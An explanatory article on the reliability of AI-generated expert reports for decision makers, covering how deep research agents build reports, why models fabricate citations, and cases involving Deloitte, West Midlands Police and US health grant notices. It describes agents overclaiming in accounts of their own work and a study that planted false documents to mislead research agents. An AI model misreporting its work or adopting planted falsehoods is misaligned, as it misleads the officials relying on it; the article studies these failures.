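# Reliability of AI-generated expert reports submitted to decision makers

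## What is an AI-generated expert report, and how is one made?

An AI-generated expert report is a document written as expert advice, largely by an AI system, whoever signs it. It goes to a decision maker, such as a judge, minister, board or regulator, who will act on it. The text comes from a language model, a program that learns from very large collections of text to continue a passage with likely words. Many of the systems built around these models can also search the web, open pages and attach references, so the report looks much like the work of a consultancy or a university department.

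Decision makers commission expert reports because they have to settle matters they cannot judge for themselves. *Expertise and public policy*, a guide by Thomas and Buckmaster from Australia's Parliamentary Library, says that experts help policy makers with the substance of complex questions and also give them "an authoritative basis for legitimate decision making". Charles Arthur Willard, of the University of Louisville, thinks this dependence is inescapable and that requiring each official to master every field is no solution. He also warns that deference to authority tends to close off debate.

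The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should weigh the testimony of experts and choose between rivals. Someone who cannot test the claims directly can consider the expert's training, record and possible interest in the outcome, and whether other specialists accept the method. Even an outsider can also see whether the document's argument is coherent and has sources. Ten well-referenced pages used to be fair evidence that somebody had spent weeks reading, but they are much weaker evidence now.

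In an invented case, a health ministry must decide whether to pay for home monitoring of people with heart failure. Patients would use a scale and a blood-pressure cuff that send readings to a nurse each morning. The official in charge, a lawyer by training, receives a ten-page review with a one-page summary, forty references and a methods section. It recommends national funding on the grounds that monitoring cuts hospital readmissions by a fifth.

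### Four kinds of document

The ministry's review is a consultancy or policy report, which gathers evidence on what to do and recommends an answer. Other kinds of report could cover the same subject. If a monitored patient died and the family sued, an expert report for the court would answer set questions about that patient's care, and its author might have to defend it in the witness box. An audit would give an opinion on whether hospitals' use of the ministry's money met a fixed standard, such as the terms of the grant. An evaluation summary would condense test results, such as those for the monitor's alarm software, for people who will not read the full results.

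Readers take different things on trust depending on the document. An official reading a policy report mainly trusts the selection of evidence, because the official never sees the trials that were left out. A judge trusts a medical expert to apply general medical knowledge properly to one patient. The reader of an audit trusts that the auditor looked at the invoices. The reader of an evaluation summary trusts that whoever shortened the account kept the bad results.

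### Who stands behind the text

Readers cannot tell from the cover page of the ministry's review how the text was produced. A professor of cardiology may have had a language model draft it, then corrected the draft and signed it. In that case a human expert is responsible for the content, but her signature does not show how much of the reading she did herself.

Alternatively, a junior consultant may have typed the ministry's question into a commercial AI system and submitted the output without any expert input. The firm's logo may be on the front, but nobody involved could explain why page 6 leaves out a large trial.

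An AI agent, a language model that can run searches and programs and act on the results, may also report on its own work. Suppose the ministry gave an agent its hospital records, and the agent ran the statistics and wrote up what it had done. The ministry would then depend on the agent for both the finding and the account of how it was reached. The independent check is the trace, the stored record of the agent's searches, tool calls and outputs. Agents' reports on their own work have particular failings, which can also appear in the other arrangements. For example, the professor may sign a review whose method section an agent wrote about its own searches.

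### How a deep research agent makes a report

An unsigned ten-page review may well come from a deep research agent, an AI system that plans searches, reads sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI, Google, Perplexity and Elicit all offer one. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), the designs are converging on a single loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesising. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) divides the work into planning, question development, web exploration and report generation.

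Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, write the loop down formally, and their notation brings out something easy to miss. The agent keeps a research state *s*, which holds the current plan, the evidence so far and its own working notes. At each step *t* it takes an action *a* (plan, search, read, analyse or synthesise), receives an output *o*, and updates the state:

*s*ₜ = U(*s*ₜ₋₁, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ)

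After the last step *T*, the agent writes the report, *r* = G(*s*_T), from its state and not directly from the sources. If a qualification dropped out of the notes along the way, the report will omit it too unless the agent goes back to the source.

The agent first plans the report by breaking the ministry's question into smaller ones, perhaps whether monitoring reduces readmissions, what it costs and which patients benefit. If the plan omits harm from false alarms, the report will probably omit it too, and nothing in the text will show that it is missing. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes several open-source systems. One of them, MS-Agent, makes its plan before searching the web, so the plan can draw only on the request and what the model learned in training.

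The agent then sends queries to a search engine and gets back titles, addresses and short snippets. In *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined step-by-step traces and classified the faults. Some agents rely on the snippets and never open the page. A snippet might include the words "significantly fewer readmissions" while a table in the full article shows that the difference disappeared after six months. Other agents repeat a vague query nearly unchanged, or follow marginal links for many steps. Some stop too soon, which Yu and colleagues often saw in tasks that require an exhaustive search. A review of all the trials on a treatment requires such a search.

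An agent can also fail to read a source it has found. Some links are dead, some sites block automated visitors, and the agent may be unable to process a video or an interactive chart. The evidence could therefore omit a medical journal that blocks automated access but include a manufacturer's press release. Even when a page opens, the agent may not get all of it. MS-Agent, for example, has a small model summarize each page and cuts the text off at 50,000 characters. Yu and colleagues also describe agents that had the relevant passage but did not use it.

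A long search yields more text than a model can conveniently work with, so the agent takes notes. *QUEST* (2026), a project to train such agents, has them keep compact summaries of what they have gathered. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues examined, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the condensed versions, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They liken this to a game of telephone. When they compared each component's output with its input, the components that summarised one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, and those that merged several documents did much worse. In the ministry's case, two trials on patients just discharged from hospital and one on stable patients could end up as a single note that "trials found fewer readmissions", which would omit that the scheme did nothing for the stable patients.

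In synthesis, the agent turns its notes into an argument. Yu and colleagues found that when sources conflict, agents may not examine the conflict and may rely on whichever source appeared early or prominently. Agents may also fill gaps from memory, for example by supplying a figure under the heading "Cost per patient" when the search found none. As material accumulates, the text can drift from the ministry's question to side issues.

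Zhu and colleagues tested how much damage one bad source can do at this point. They wrote false but credible-looking documents, placed them among the material the agents could retrieve, and counted only reports that endorsed the false conclusion as their own. One planted document was often enough to produce such a report. Its rank in the search results hardly mattered, but it did more harm when it arrived just before the final synthesis. The test included only documents that five language models, including the three used by the open-source agents, had each identified as misleading when asked to check them. The models could evidently catch the falsehoods, but often did not during the research. By default, the planted documents imitated papers from high-authority institutions, so the result applies more to well-disguised falsehoods than to ordinary unreliable web pages.

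Last, the agent attaches citations. Hirsch and colleagues distinguish four faults that can arise whenever text passes from one component to the next:

- The new sentence has no full support in the material that the component received. They call this a hallucination, the usual word for fluent false or unsupported output.
- The sentence has support, but only in a note that itself had no source.
- The note had a source and the citation got lost. In one of their examples, a sentence about Berkshire Hathaway's 1992 shareholder letter reached the report without its reference.
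- The citation covers only part of the sentence. A press release from the accounting firm PwC supported a billion-dollar investment in AI, but the share of annual fee income in the same sentence came from elsewhere.

The last of these is hard to detect from the report alone. If the ministry reads that monitoring "cuts readmissions by a fifth at a cost of 40 euros a month", and the report cites a real trial, that trial may well contain the first figure but not the second. The cost is then an unsupported claim, meaning that the cited source exists but does not back it.

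### Why a model can cite a work that does not exist

A fabricated citation is a reference to a work, case or page that does not exist. A language model can produce one because it is trained on which words tend to follow which and does not contain a catalogue of published works. References have a very regular format (surnames, year, title, journal, volume, pages), which makes the format easy to learn. But no rule predicts which surnames go with which title, so the model has to learn that separately for each work.

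For example, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent paper when asked for papers on a marketing technique. The reference included some real authors' names, the opening of a real title and the name of a real journal, apparently drawn from different publications. The rest of the title and the numbers were fictitious.

Niimi then had the model produce 100 computer science references without web access and checked them by hand. The model reproduced references to frequently cited works more accurately, with a turning point at around 90 citations and nearly verbatim recall from about 1,200. Titles and first authors became accurate at the lowest citation counts. Journals and page numbers required far higher counts, and publication years were unreliable at every level. The study tested one model on a small sample, so its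 thresholds should not be applied to other systems. The same pattern is plausible in the ministry's review, where the model probably gets the landmark heart failure trial right and is more likely to garble or invent the small regional study.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general argument. It proves that a model generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the rate at which it would missort statements into true and false. A model can't sort statements about facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, unless its training text contains those facts often enough. After its first stage of training, it should therefore get wrong at least the fraction of such facts that appear only once in that text, even if the text contains no errors. The details of an obscure article are much like birthdays, because they follow little pattern and probably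 appear rarely in the training text.

Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most of the tests developers use to compare models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a blank. A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point on average, compared with zero for admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular models, none of them searching the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title.

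Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a circuit in one model, Claude, that by default leads it to answer that it has too little information. Features that respond to familiar names switch this circuit off. If the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person, the circuit may still switch off, and the model then invents a plausible answer. This could well happen when someone asks for an eminent cardiologist's papers. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, so other mechanisms may also lead to invented answers.

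*BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes references to papers that do not exist from references to real papers with the wrong authors, year or journal. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), an audit of several models, found that most false references were distorted versions of real works. These are harder for an official to catch, because a search turns up a very similar reference and a hurried checker will accept the match.

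*Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) explains that a model with access to a database may still corrupt or invent details while it processes the search results. Software can catch some of these errors afterwards. Hirsch and colleagues compared the web addresses in each report with the pages that the system had retrieved, according to the trace, and discarded any addresses that did not match.

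### Four things a reader can check

The official with the ten-page review can check its sources, its inferences, its presentation and who did the work. Any one of these can have problems even if the others are sound.

Checking sources means finding out whether each cited work exists and whether it supports the sentence that cites it. In a report on a heart device, for example, one reference may be fabricated and another may be a real trial of a different device. A librarian could discover that the first doesn't exist without knowing any cardiology, and a careful reader could probably notice that the second is about the wrong device.

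Suppose all forty references are sound. The trials took place in city hospitals with nurses on call at night, but the review recommends the scheme for the whole country, including districts where no nurse would see the morning's readings until the next day. The trials are not evidence that the scheme would work in those districts. The ministry would have to know what made the scheme work in the trials to notice this, and it commissioned the review because it lacked that knowledge.

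Presentation concerns what a reader concludes from the report. The summary on page 1 gives the fall in readmissions after thirty days, and page 7 shows that the fall has disappeared by six months. Both statements are true and correctly cited, but an official who has time only for page 1 will tell the minister that monitoring keeps people out of hospital. If nobody meant to deceive, this is an unintended misleading presentation. A reviewer would catch it by comparing the two pages, but not by checking each sentence against its reference.

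The method section contains the sentence "Two reviewers independently screened 212 studies." The trace might show that a single agent opened 31 pages. That would be overclaiming, which means reporting more work, checking or success than the record of the work shows. It matters even if every finding in the review is right, because the claim about two reviewers led the official to give the findings more weight. The ministry can't tell from the ten-page review who did the screening. It needs the trace or an author who can describe what she did, and it should ask for one of these when it commissions the review.

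## What has happened when flawed AI reports reached decision makers?

In four cases from 2025 and 2026, the public record is detailed enough to trace a false item from the document to the people who relied on it. Two concern consultancy reports by Deloitte, one a police report about a football match, and one a set of notices for American health grants. In the first three, AI seems to have supplied only parts of the document, so they are not fully AI-generated expert reports. In the American case, a judge suspects that AI was used, but nobody has proved it.

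### Australia's welfare compliance review

The Targeted Compliance Framework is the set of rules and software Australia uses to penalise jobseekers who do not meet the conditions of their benefits. In December 2024 the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired Deloitte to examine whether the software followed the law and the department's own policy. The contract was worth about A$440,000, and the final report, dated 4 July 2025, was 237 pages long.

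Six of Deloitte's footnotes, each with its own page range, cited a nonexistent book on the rule of law in the welfare state and attributed it to Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the University of Sydney. Deloitte also attributed a second nonexistent book to her and a nonexistent article to Carolyn Adams, and it cited a real article by the welfare scholar Terry Carney under the wrong title.

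According to Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*, Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the same university, noticed the first book because he had never heard of it and its title was outside Crawford's field. He alerted the press, and on 22 August a journalist from the *Australian Financial Review* sent questions to Deloitte and the department. The department's staff had already been through the footnotes. In an email of 1 July, included in the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *TCF Assurance Review* (2025), they listed eleven footnotes with broken links as formatting problems. They were checking whether links worked, which would not have exposed the invented books because those had no links.

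Deloitte replied on 22 August that the errors were confined to the footnotes and reference list. Five days later, the journalist asked about a quotation that Deloitte had attributed to a "Justice Davis" of the Federal Court, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of the court's orders. The quotation concerned the evidence a decision maker needs before claiming a debt from someone on benefits. The judge's name is Davies, and the orders contain neither those paragraphs nor the quotation. The case number Deloitte gave belongs to an unrelated migration case.

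In a letter to the Department of Finance on 2 September, Deloitte (2025) explained how the errors had happened. Shortly before issuing the report, its team had used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house system that runs on OpenAI's models, to complete a source list and draft citations in the right style and to shorten a summary of the court case. Staff then reviewed the output, corrected some errors and missed others. On this account, the errors came in while the tools were working on material the team had supplied, and nobody had asked them to find a source or make an argument.

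The employment department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the software's code, but Deloitte had not told it about these other uses. In *Urgent response requested*, Rishniw (2025), the department's deputy secretary, objected that Deloitte had never told her department that AI caused the errors, although it had assured the Department of Finance that it had done so. She asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587.11 including tax.

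Official figures for the refund agree, though other accounts have differed. A department spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had repaid more than A$97,000. The Australian Greens' press release *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025) attributes the figure of A$97,587 to the Finance Department's evidence at a Senate hearing. That is about 22 per cent of the contract. In Deloitte's *Apology* (2025), the firm's Australian chief executive accepted that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

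The department's decisions probably did not depend on the false items. Deloitte's main task was to compare the software with the law, and it also drew on interviews and internal documents. Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* notes that a separate investigation by the Commonwealth Ombudsman had just found that agencies had cancelled benefits unlawfully. The department has started on the review's urgent actions, and nobody has shown that any of these rested on an invented source. Still, the false quotation was about what the law requires, and Deloitte was measuring the software against the law.

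### A health workforce plan in Newfoundland and Labrador

In May 2025 the government of the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador released a 526-page report on its health workforce, for which it had paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million. The province was short of nurses and doctors, and its health department wanted advice on issues such as virtual care and incentives to keep staff.

An investigation by the *Independent*, a local news outlet, uncovered the errors six months later. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) reports that the journalists found citations to papers that do not exist, some under the names of real researchers. Some of the supposed co-authors said they had never worked together. Gail Tomblin Murphy, of Dalhousie University's nursing school, said that the paper under her name did not exist and that she had worked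 with only three of its six other listed authors.

Deloitte Canada said that it had not used AI to write the report, only to support "a small number of research citations". It promised corrections and stood by the report's recommendations. When the story broke, the report was still on the government's website, the government had not publicly addressed the problem, and no refund had been announced. The premier, who inherited the plan, had taken office the month before.

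No public evidence ties a particular staffing decision to one of the false papers. But the errors affected the advice more directly than most of those in Australia, because the *Independent* found that Deloitte had drawn conclusions in its cost-effectiveness analyses from made-up papers. If a ministry read that bonuses retain nurses more cheaply than better rosters do, and the figure for bonuses came from a paper that doesn't exist, correcting the footnote would not fix the comparison, because the bonus figure would still have no source.

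### A police report and a match that never took place

Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council's safety advisory group had to advise on whether visiting fans could attend, and relied on West Midlands Police to assess the risk. Officers briefed the group orally on 7 and 16 October. On 16 October the group decided that Maccabi fans should get no tickets. After heavy public criticism, the group's chair asked for the intelligence in writing, and the police produced a report for a further meeting on 24 October.

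In that report, the police wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The Home Secretary asked the Chief Inspector of Constabulary to investigate. According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), one interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it a hallucination. The chief constable had told the inspectors and a parliamentary committee that the force had not used AI for the report. The Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him, and he retired within days.

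The group made its original decision after the oral briefings, and Cooke found that the briefing on 16 October did not contain the errors of the later report. These dates do not fit some coverage, which has linked the invented match to the ban. However, Cooke added that the report's errors would have been in the commanders' minds when they chose their recommendation, though he gave no date for the Copilot search. The invented match could also have had some influence on 24 October, because the chair had promised "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue" based on the written report.

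The report's other errors were probably more important than the sentence about West Ham. They all made the Maccabi fans look more dangerous, while that sentence, as Cooke quotes it, mentions no disorder. The police wrote that 5,000 officers had been on duty when Maccabi played Ajax in Amsterdam in 2024. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that the number was 1,200, and that they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris. The police also wrote that Maccabi fans had thrown members of the public into the river, but the Dutch police knew of one Maccabi fan whom others had thrown into a canal. Cooke attributed the exaggeration to confirmation bias and found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit. He did not connect these errors with AI in his letter.

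### Grant notices in the United States

In the American case, the decision maker itself issued the flawed document. On 23 June 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices inviting applications for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy. Congress requires three quarters of the grant money to go to replicating programmes that rigorous evaluation has proven effective. HHS added a requirement that applicants teach abstinence and "body literacy", by which it meant an understanding of how a healthy body functions. Three days later, HHS terminated nearly all existing grants.

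Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued. With their motion they filed a declaration by Kate Talmor, who reported that five of the seven articles cited in the notices could not be found as cited. Two appeared to be entirely invented, and the other three resembled articles published in different journals. Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) that studies which do not exist, or do not support the claim, are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He made no finding about how HHS had written the notices.

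On 19 August Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from implementing the new policy until he gives a final ruling. The judge found that HHS had probably left key terms too vague to follow, ignored evidence that abstinence-only teaching does not work, and changed its position without acknowledging it. He also found that officials had backed their requirements with studies that appear not to exist. HealthDay's *Community health grants spared for now* (2026) presents the order as a ruling about those studies, but they take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion, and he would very likely have granted the injunction even if every citation had been correct. He was unsure that his court had the power to restore the grants that HHS had already terminated, so he did not restore them.

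The false studies probably did not lead HHS to its policy either. Government lawyers told the court that the notices reflected the administration's priorities. HHS had also tried to impose several of the same requirements in a July 2025 policy notice, which another judge struck down. This sequence suggests that officials chose the policy first and then looked for studies to support it.

### Other publications and the court database

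In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that the "Make America Healthy Again" report, from a presidential commission on children's health, cited studies that do not exist. The White House blamed the errors on formatting. South Africa's government withdrew a draft national policy on AI after fictitious references were discovered in it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, published threat reports with faulty references.

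Deloitte's main competitors, EY, KPMG and PwC, have had problems with references in their own publications. GPTZero, which found several of these cases, sells software for detecting AI text and false citations. It benefits from the publicity and is likely to look where its software works best, so its findings don't show how common the problem is. But anyone can easily check each case by searching for the cited paper.

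The largest collection of cases comes from the courts. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of well over a thousand decisions in which a court dealt with material that an AI system had invented. Most concern lawyers, or people representing themselves, who cited precedents that do not exist. Only a small share concern experts, although judges have sanctioned or excluded some expert witnesses over their use of AI.

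Courts hear far more legal argument than expert evidence, and a false precedent is unusually easy to find. The opposing lawyer has every reason to look the case up, the judge's staff may do the same, and searching a legal database takes a minute. No comparable database holds the unpublished facts on which an engineer or a doctor bases an opinion. A higher number of known errors by lawyers therefore does not show that experts are more careful.

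### Why the known cases look alike

Nearly all of these cases came to light because somebody looked for something that should have existed and could not find it. Rudge could doubt a book title without understanding the welfare department's software, and Tomblin Murphy only had to remember what she had written. Such checks take little effort, and their results are hard to dispute.

Other faults are much harder to find. In the Australian review, AI did its most substantial work on the code, for which the department had approved a ChatGPT-based tool. If that tool had misread a rule about when a payment stops, a welfare scholar could hardly have discovered the error from the published report, because finding it would have required the code, the legislation and someone who could read both. The absence of public complaints about the code analysis is therefore weak evidence that it was sound.

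Suppose, for illustration, that 100 reports contain a fabricated citation and another 100 draw a wrong conclusion from genuine sources. If readers catch half of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, the public will hear of 50 fabricated citations and two wrong conclusions. Fabrication will look 25 times as common as wrong conclusions, even though the two faults are equally frequent.

The reports in the known cases were also unusual. They were public, dealt with disputed subjects, and had readers with a reason to look for mistakes: a welfare scholar, a local newspaper, and four organisations suing the government. In the Australian case, according to the Greens, the Finance Department admitted that it had learned of the errors from the press. A confidential paper for a company's board has no such readers. Nobody knows how many reports have gone unexamined, so an error rate cannot be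 calculated from the known cases.

AI may not be to blame for every wrong reference in these reports. People cited sources wrongly before language models existed, and they mix up journals too. When staff at the employment department checked Deloitte's footnotes one by one, they found a misspelt first name and a report credited to the wrong parliamentary committee, as well as invented books. The staff were also inconsistent, flagging a wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in one footnote but accepting the same number as accurate in another.

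### Were the findings unaffected?

Deloitte in Australia, Deloitte in Canada and the Trump administration all conceded errors in the references but maintained that the substance was still valid. This can be true, because a team may reach its conclusions from interviews and data and introduce errors into the footnotes afterwards. That is roughly what Deloitte says happened in Australia.

But Deloitte gave that assurance before doing the checks that could support it. On 22 August it confirmed that the errors "in no way impact or affect the substantive content". The false quotation from the court surfaced five days later, and Deloitte later had to revise its summary of the case on page 58. The department's staff also could not find at least nine works beyond those in the journalist's first enquiry, although some may exist under slightly different details. After a review under its chief risk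 officer, Deloitte delivered a corrected version on 26 September and repeated that the findings had not changed. That version needed correcting too, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records a further update on 3 February 2026.

The replacement references are more troubling. In its first list of corrections, Deloitte replaced all six citations of Crawford's nonexistent book with a single chapter she wrote with two colleagues, without page numbers. It replaced Adams's supposed article on social security with her article on the structure of the information commissioner's office and a work by two other authors. If Deloitte's staff had taken the original statement from a source, they could have gone back to it. A substitute on a different subject suggests that the statement came first and somebody found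 support for it later.

Even a source cited with the correct title may not support the claim. Deloitte had cited Carney's article in support of a modular design for the new software, but the journalist pointed out that Carney was arguing against excessively restrictive conditions on benefits. Deloitte answered that the conflict was "largely academic", since a modular system would allow the human assessment of individual cases that rigid software prevents. That may be a good argument for the design, but it is Deloitte's own, and an official who saw the footnote would have thought an independent scholar had made it.

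To test the defence that the errors did not affect a report's findings, someone other than the author would have to find the statements that relied on each false item and remove any that nothing else in the file supports. If the recommendation still follows from what remains, the findings are unaffected. For the Newfoundland report, this would mean redoing the cost-effectiveness calculations without the figures or assumptions that came from nonexistent papers. Deloitte Canada was still making its corrections when it announced that they did not change the findings.

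American courts judge a federal agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, so it cannot repair its reasoning in this way. When government lawyers offered the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia a milder reading of the grant requirements, Cooper rejected it because it came from them, not HHS. A ministry that buys a consultancy report has such protection only if it writes it into the contract.

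## How does an AI report differ from a human expert's testimony?

Courts have long relied on experts whose work they cannot check. A judge can examine an expert witness's qualifications, hold the witness to a duty and an oath, and let the other side question the witness. A careless witness may also face a lawsuit or lose future work. Ministries and boards rarely have all these safeguards, but comparing an AI report against them shows what it lacks.

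The answer depends on who takes responsibility for the text. Suppose the health ministry's decision on heart monitors ends up in court. The review may have come from the professor who signed a model's draft, the junior consultant who passed on a system's output, or the agent that reported on its own analysis.

### What stands behind an expert's opinion

In American federal courts, a hired expert normally has to sign a report that lists their opinions and reasons, qualifications, recent publications, earlier cases and fee. The other side can then discover, for example, that a cardiologist has not treated heart failure for twenty years. The professor would pass this check, but her qualifications support only the parts of the review that she read closely. The consultant has no relevant qualifications. The agent has no career to examine, and the nearest equivalent is its test scores.

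In England and Wales, experts in civil cases have a duty to help the court that overrides any obligation to whoever pays them. The American federal rules have no equivalent provision and rely more on the opposing party to expose partisanship. The professor would take on whatever duty the court imposes, while the consultant works for a firm that answers to a client. The ministry could instruct the agent to be impartial, which might improve the report, but it could not penalise the agent for ignoring the instruction.

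Experts also swear to tell the truth, or sign a written declaration under penalty of perjury. Perjury covers only deliberate falsehoods, so a professor who overlooks an invented reference has not committed it. The consultant can honestly swear only to what he typed and what the AI returned. The agent could add an oath to its report, but it would face no penalty if the report were false.

Cross-examination matters most when a report leaves something out. If the professor decided to omit a large trial, she can explain why, but if the model omitted it, she can only describe what she checked. The consultant can describe his prompt. A lawyer could question the agent at length, but the trace would be better evidence, because the agent would be writing a new explanation after the event, which might not match what it had done.

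Clients in England have been able to sue their own experts for negligence since a Supreme Court decision in 2011. American states differ on whether clients can do this. The ministry might therefore be able to sue the professor or the consultant's firm, but it cannot sue an AI agent, and a claim against the developer would depend heavily on the contract. Lawyers who fail to check an expert's use of AI may also face court sanctions, professional discipline and malpractice claims, according to Brewster in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence*. He suggests that lawyers write agreed damages into their experts' contracts.

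A professor who testifies as an expert risks her reputation in every case, because lawyers considering hiring her will read what the last judge wrote about her. A consulting firm also has a reputation to protect, though one bad report is a small part of its business. An AI developer's reputation depends on an enormous number of outputs, so one faulty report, such as a review of heart monitors, would barely affect it.

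### Why questioning the user does not test the machine

Berkeley law professor Andrea Roth gave the standard account of this problem in *Machine Testimony* (2017). When someone offers a machine's output as true, she argued, the court may depend on the machine as a source much as it depends on a witness. A human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, or misperceive or misremember events, and oaths and cross-examination developed to deal with these dangers. With a machine, the dangers are that its design may produce false results, its output may be ambiguous, or its analysis may be unsound.

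The person who operates a machine may know nothing about its faults. A police officer can use a breath-testing device as the manual requires and testify truthfully, even if a software fault makes every reading too high. Cross-examination would show that the officer followed the manual, but finding the fault would require access to the device or its test records. Roth therefore proposed safeguards aimed at the machine, including disclosure before trial, access for the other side and testing in the courtroom.

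A chatbot's output is harder to test than that of a machine that does one job, such as a breath-testing device. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the prompt, the version of the model and the web pages it retrieves, and even the same prompt can produce different answers. If the person who prompted the model cannot say exactly what they typed, the other side cannot begin to test the output.

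A dispute over contaminated blood-pressure medicine shows what questioning a human expert can and cannot reveal. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* (2025) quotes both sides on Dr Sawyer, an expert for the plaintiffs whose report had ten faulty references. According to the defendants, he testified that nonexistent articles were real and that he had reviewed them, and admitted only after repeated questions that the citations were false and had come from either Google or AI. The plaintiffs replied that the references mostly concerned background facts and that he had explained his use of AI openly. The questioning revealed that he had not checked his sources, but not which tool he had used, so nobody could examine what else it might have got wrong.

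The court-appointed official who heard the dispute admitted Sawyer's opinions because he considered the underlying method sound. He thought the false citations might justify making the plaintiffs pay costs, and that the defence could question Sawyer about them at trial. The defendants won the case on other grounds before any jury heard Sawyer.

The defence-side Drug and Device Law Blog argues that courts pay too much attention to invented citations. It says judges should not let an expert simply repeat a program's opinion, because they do not let one expert simply repeat another's. One objection is that experts constantly rely on machines they cannot explain. A cardiologist, for example, may have only a vague idea of how an ultrasound scanner turns echoes into a picture. But other people have tested the scanner for that purpose, and the cardiologist can often tell when the picture looks wrong.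 The blog's argument is strongest when the AI system has not been tested for its task and the expert cannot tell when its output looks wrong.

### Human experts take sides too

The comparison so far makes human experts look better than they are. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders from case files, using two common risk-assessment instruments. The researchers led some experts to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

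Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations, which would put the average prosecution-side score above about 80 per cent of defence-side scores if scores follow a bell curve. The gap was wider on the instrument that leaves more to the scorer's judgement. Both groups read the same files, so differences between the offenders cannot explain the gap.

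This effect, called adversarial allegiance, appeared even though the experts had qualifications and professional reputations. It may well be larger in real cases, where an expert can spend months with one side's lawyers and hope for more work from them. Lawyers can also choose an expert whose views already suit them, which the experiment was designed to exclude.

Nobody could repeat this experiment on a single expert during a trial, because the professor can't forget who hired her, but it would be fairly easy with an AI system. The ministry could give the agent the same hospital records 200 times, saying in half the runs that the manufacturer had commissioned the report and in the other half that the ministry had. Suppose the agent recommended funding in 70 of the 100 runs that named the manufacturer and 40 of the 100 that named the ministry. The ministry would then know that the client's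 name alone changed how often the agent recommended funding by 30 percentage points. It could also test how the agent handles false alarms or missing records, without tiring the agent or paying it by the hour.

The ease of running a question repeatedly also helps a client who wants a particular answer. A manufacturer can run the question twenty times, submit the most favourable report and delete the rest. Shopping around among human experts takes longer, costs far more and leaves people who remember being asked. Easy repetition is therefore an advantage over human experts only if the other side, or the ministry, gets access to the same system, the prompts and all the runs.

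### Four American cases

In *Matter of Weber* (Schopf, 2024), a family dispute over a trust in New York State, Owen Weber claimed that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a holiday property in the Bahamas years earlier. His expert, Charles Ranson, estimated what the proceeds would have earned in an index fund and cross-checked his calculations with Microsoft Copilot. Ranson could not recall what he had typed into Copilot, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. He insisted that such tools were generally accepted in his field but could not name a publication that supported this.

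Schopf, the judge, tested Copilot himself by asking it on three court computers what $250,000 invested in the fund at the end of 2004 would have been worth in January 2021. The answers were about $949,000, $948,000 and $951,000, which differ by only about 0.3 per cent, but a calculation from fixed data should give the same result every time. He also asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, and treated its advice to consult experts as a sign that its developers saw the need for human supervision. That question was a much weaker test, because a language model can produce cautious statements about itself whether or not its figures are right.

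Schopf had already rejected Ranson's damages estimate for reasons unrelated to AI. Ranson had started the calculation more than three years too early, ignored the proceeds of the property's sale, and, because of the cost, skipped the analysis that he called the industry standard. Schopf objected to Copilot because the method behind its output was missing. He held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that a hearing should then establish whether the relevant field generally accepts the method.

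*Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, objects to a special rule for AI. It argues that an expert who calculates returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and that the same duty should cover a chatbot. That seems right, but a chatbot requires a fuller record. The other side can reproduce a figure from the spreadsheet, but with only Ranson's prompt it might have got a fourth answer, so it would also have needed the original output.

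In *Kohls v. Ellison*, Minnesota's attorney general was defending a law against election deepfakes and submitted a declaration on their dangers by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and expert on AI and misinformation. Hancock had drafted the declaration with the help of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. In its January 2025 order, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota noted that Hancock usually checked the references in his academic articles with software but had not done so for the declaration.

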